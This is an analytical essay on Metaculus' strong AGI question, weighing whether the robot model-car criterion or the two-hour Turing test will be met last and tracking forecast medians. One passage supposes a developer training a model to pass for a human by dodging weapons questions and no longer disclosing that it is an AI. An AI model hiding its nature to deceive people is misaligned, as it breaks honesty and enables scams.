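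## Whether the robot criterion will be met last

The strong AGI question can't resolve until one system meets all four criteria, so the slowest criterion sets the earliest possible date. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates on which AI systems first meet each criterion, the resolution date *T* satisfies

*T* ≥ max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄)

The question can resolve later than the date when the last criterion is first met, because different systems may be the first to meet different criteria. If a chatbot passed the Turing test in 2028 and an unrelated robot assembled the model Ferrari in 2029, the question would stay open until a single system could do both.

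The chance of resolution by a given date therefore can't exceed the chance for the hardest criterion alone, and it is usually lower. Suppose AI is certain to meet the MMLU and APPS criteria by 2030 and has an even chance of meeting each of the other two, the Turing test and the robot. The chance of meeting all four is at most 50%. If the Turing test and the robot are independent, it is only 25%, and the median for the whole question falls after 2030 even though neither criterion's own median does. So a late forecast doesn't prove that forecasters expect any one criterion to take a long time.

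### Where the other three criteria stand

MMLU is no longer an obstacle. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025), a survey of prediction markets, reports an average of 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, just short of the required 90%. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% later in 2024, and stronger models have followed. The old floor of 75% in every subject would have been harder to meet, because a few subjects, especially virology, contain many questions with faulty answers, and even a model that knew the subject well would lose marks on them. Metaculus had dropped the floor by 26 February 2026, when Longterm Wiki copied the page.

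APPS is less certain, because developers rarely report scores on it any more. Ånestrand found a result of 22% for GPT-4 and guessed, from progress on another coding benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 would get more than 50%. Models have improved greatly since then. The coding agents in Xiao and colleagues' robot experiments rewrote training code on their own, which is much harder than solving an interview problem. The remaining doubt is about the benchmark, because a program has to pass every test case, so a correct program fails if any test case is wrong. If more than a tenth of the interview-level problems had this fault, no model could reach 90% by writing correct programs.

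There seems to be no published Turing test trial under the strong question's conditions. The closest well-known result is from the University of California San Diego. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that some models fooled judges more than half the time when the researchers told them to adopt a specific human personality. According to Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, the conversations lasted 5 or 15 minutes, and the models won by being direct and making relatable mistakes. Even the longer conversations lasted an eighth of the required two hours. With more time, a judge can check whether a candidate contradicts itself, or set tasks that a person would do slowly and badly.

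Such differences in design matter. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) compared identical models in a simple and an enhanced version of the test, and found that the setting, choice of participants and duration all had important effects on the result. Audio may add another difficulty. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), researchers collected 2,968 judgements on conversations involving nine speech-to-speech systems and 28 people, and none of the systems passed. The strong question requires only audio files, though, so a system could prepare each recording before sending it.

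### The case for the robot criterion

The Turing test and the robot criterion are therefore the two serious candidates for the last criterion that AI meets. Robots have further to go. Models have already passed a short Turing test, and a two-hour test requires more of the same ability under closer questioning. In the best comparable assembly result, a robot succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at a toy with seven parts to fit, whereas the Ferrari takes 717 steps.

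Ånestrand judged in February 2025 that AI was furthest from meeting the robot and APPS criteria, but coding was improving very fast and robotics was lagging. Todd (2025), in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, considered the question too strict because AI might meet its robot criterion only after it could do remote jobs or help with scientific research.

Practice is also much slower for a robot. A developer can run thousands of trial conversations at once with copies of an AI model. But each attempt at the kit occupies a pair of arms for hours or days and uses up decals and glue, and a failure near the end may ruin the car. Simulation helps with the screws and pins, but a soft fuel line is harder to simulate well enough for the skill to transfer to the real kit.

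### What else could come last

The Turing test could still take longer, for reasons that have little to do with ability. In an online discussion of the two AGI questions, David Mathers repeated another forecaster's point that a judge can expose any mainstream chatbot by asking how to make chemical weapons. A person might joke or admit to having no idea, while the chatbot explains why it must refuse. Many public models also disclose that they are AI when asked. Someone has to build a system that passes, even if a developer could easily do so. One participant replied that the medians were too early unless forecasters expected this problem to disappear within three years.

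Refusals and disclosure are probably fixable. A developer could train a version of the model to brush off the chemical weapons question as a person would, without revealing anything dangerous. The San Diego results suggest that telling a model to play a character already helps a lot. But companies may hesitate to advertise such a model, since the same study prompted warnings about scams and political persuasion by "counterfeit people".

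Better detection is a more serious obstacle. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the newest models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. Barnett's rules specify human judges but leave open whether those judges may consult a model. If they may, a system would have to write for two hours without being detected by an AI that might be as capable as it is. Systems could then still be failing the test long after robots had learned to build model cars.

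Forecasters disagree about how soon a system will pass even a text-only test. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass by 2029. Three judges must each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in all, according to the rules in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the chance of a pass at 85%. A month later, the related market listed on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52%.

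The unified-system requirement might also cause a delay, because the most natural design uses a language model to read the manual and keep a record of the build, and a separate policy to move the arms. The case for treating the two as one system is stronger if the policy can do many other jobs than if the developers trained it only on the Ferrari.

It is also possible that nobody will bother to stage the demonstration. A robotics company would probably earn less from building a model car than from a good day's work in a factory. The Long Now Foundation organises the Kurzweil–Kapor test, but apparently no one has undertaken to run the Ferrari build. A credible statement from the developers would be enough to meet the criterion, but careful developers may not want to claim an ability they haven't tested. One critic of the question, however, thought a laboratory might build a system specifically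 for these criteria to get media attention.

The equivalence wording could bring resolution forward. If a robot assembled a server or a gearbox from a printed manual, Metaculus' administrators might accept it as sufficiently similar. Manufacturers would pay for that skill, so a demonstration is more likely than with the Ferrari. The Turing criterion also allows a "sufficiently similar" test, but few businesses need a machine that can pass for a person under hostile questioning. The Turing test could easily be met last if the administrators interpret the wording generously, but the robot criterion is more likely to be last if they interpret it strictly. A determined developer could remove most of the obstacles to the Turing test by changing how a model behaves, but there is no similar shortcut for fitting the kit's fuel lines.

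### Whether the question is a good measure of AGI

Mathers argued that if the robot criterion is met last, the question could resolve well after AI has transformed much of the economy. A system that could automate all knowledge work but couldn't control a robot body would have enormous effects and still not satisfy the strong question. Mathers accepted that some reasonable definitions of AGI include manual work, so the criterion isn't a mistake in itself.

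Mathers and Todd also think the question is too easy because most of its tasks are short, and a system might complete them all without being able to carry out a project that lasts for weeks. The Ferrari is a partial exception because it requires hundreds of steps in order, but the manual lists those steps, so the system doesn't have to plan them.

Another critic went further and argued that a laboratory could pass by training one neural network on the four tasks, without gaining any wider ability. A defender of the question replied that the word "unified" rules this out. The critic answered that the word rules out a collection of separate programs, and a single network trained on several narrow tasks isn't one. The defender accepted this but pointed out that nobody seemed to be training such a network, even for the weak question. The critic is mostly right about the wording, although the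 phrase "general robotic capabilities" should exclude a robot that can build only one model car.

Manifold has a market on the same complaint, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* It resolves YES if a system meets Metaculus's criteria but the market's author finds it absurd to call that system AGI. The market stood at 76%, but apparently only seven people had traded on it.

### What the community forecasts show

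The median for the strong question has moved back and forth by about three years since the end of 2024. The table lists its median on successive dates, with the weak question's median for the same period where available.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI median | Strong AGI median | Gap | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 Dec 2026 | 1 Jan 2032 | 5 years 1 month | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | 4 Apr 2030 | – | Metaculus |
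| October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 | 5 years 8 months | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | – | Apr 2033 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | – | Sep 2032 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | Feb 2033 | 4 years 8 months | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 8 Nov 2030 | 3 years 2 months | Metaculus |

According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later during 2025. But everyone in FutureSearch's comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

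After June 2026, the strong question's median moved more than two years earlier, while the weak question's moved less than ten months earlier. The larger shift might reflect growing optimism about robots, but the later date would also have moved more if people expected all AI progress to speed up, because it was further away.

The gap between the two questions reflects more than the time robots need to catch up. The strong question also has a much longer Turing test, with images and audio, and replaces the weak question's other tasks with MMLU and APPS. Oddities in the weak question, such as its limit on SAT exams in the training data, could delay its resolution.

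In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of 10 May 2029. The human participants in Barnett's version of this test have PhD-level expertise in a science or engineering subject, according to Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* The median was about a year and a half after the weak question's and four years before the strong question's, which gives a rough idea of how much the Turing test contributes. The four-year gap could reflect the robot criterion, the unified-system requirement or doubts about staging. It could also come from differences between the forecasters, since only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, compared with about 1,800 for the strong one.

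Differences between forecasters can be larger than any effect of the robot criterion. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported on a 2022 tournament that used almost the same four criteria but replaced the model kit with *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 2060, and the experts gave 2046. Metaculus's median for the strong question was about 2040 at the time, even though that question included the robot criterion.

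The same institute's 2026 panel, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, supports the same conclusion. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition of AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was 2050, much later than Metaculus's, even though its definition didn't require robots. However, the definition set a far higher standard for office work than Metaculus's does.

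Some Metaculus forecasters may not be answering the question as written. Mathers suspected that people were forecasting their own idea of AGI, and another participant replied that users of a forecasting site ought to read the criteria. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy provides a little evidence for the suspicion. It displayed eight factors that users had listed as affecting the date, including a war over Taiwan, regulation, funding and long chains of agent actions. None mentioned robots, which is odd for a question that might depend on one, though this doesn't show what the other forecasters were thinking.

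### Narrower forecasts about robots

Questions about particular assembly tasks avoid this problem, but few people answer them. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had a median of 13 August 2030, from 19 forecasters. They listed the need for millimetre-scale precision with several components at once as a reason for delay, and assembling the Ferrari kit requires that too. A computer has far fewer parts than the kit, but the computer question requires a commercially available robot, so a laboratory prototype could build the Ferrari before any company sold a robot that could build a computer.

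A larger group of 214 forecasters answered the question about when machines will match kindergartners at LEGO. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus was 18 September 2026, with an upper quartile of March 2030. The median date has now passed. In *JARVIS*, a simulated arm with ready-made skills scored at most 17.4 out of 100. This suggests that robots were still some way from a young child's ability, so the old median was probably too early.

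The closest match to the Ferrari kit is Manifold's question about when a humanoid robot will be able to unbox a LEGO set of 5,000 or more pieces, read its manual and build it. The set must be previously unreleased, and the robot must finish in one continuous attempt without help. These terms are stricter than Metaculus's about the robot's body and prior practice, but LEGO bricks are easier to handle than the Ferrari kit's hoses and wet decals.

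In March 2026 the LEGO market's headline date was June 2034. That date is an average, so small chances of very late dates make it later. The market gave a 45% chance of success by the end of 2028 and 57% by the end of 2029, so its median fell in 2029. Manifold's mirror of the strong question showed an expected date in 2036, which is also an average and shouldn't be compared directly with Metaculus's medians. The LEGO market had only about four traders, so one confident person could have moved its median by years.
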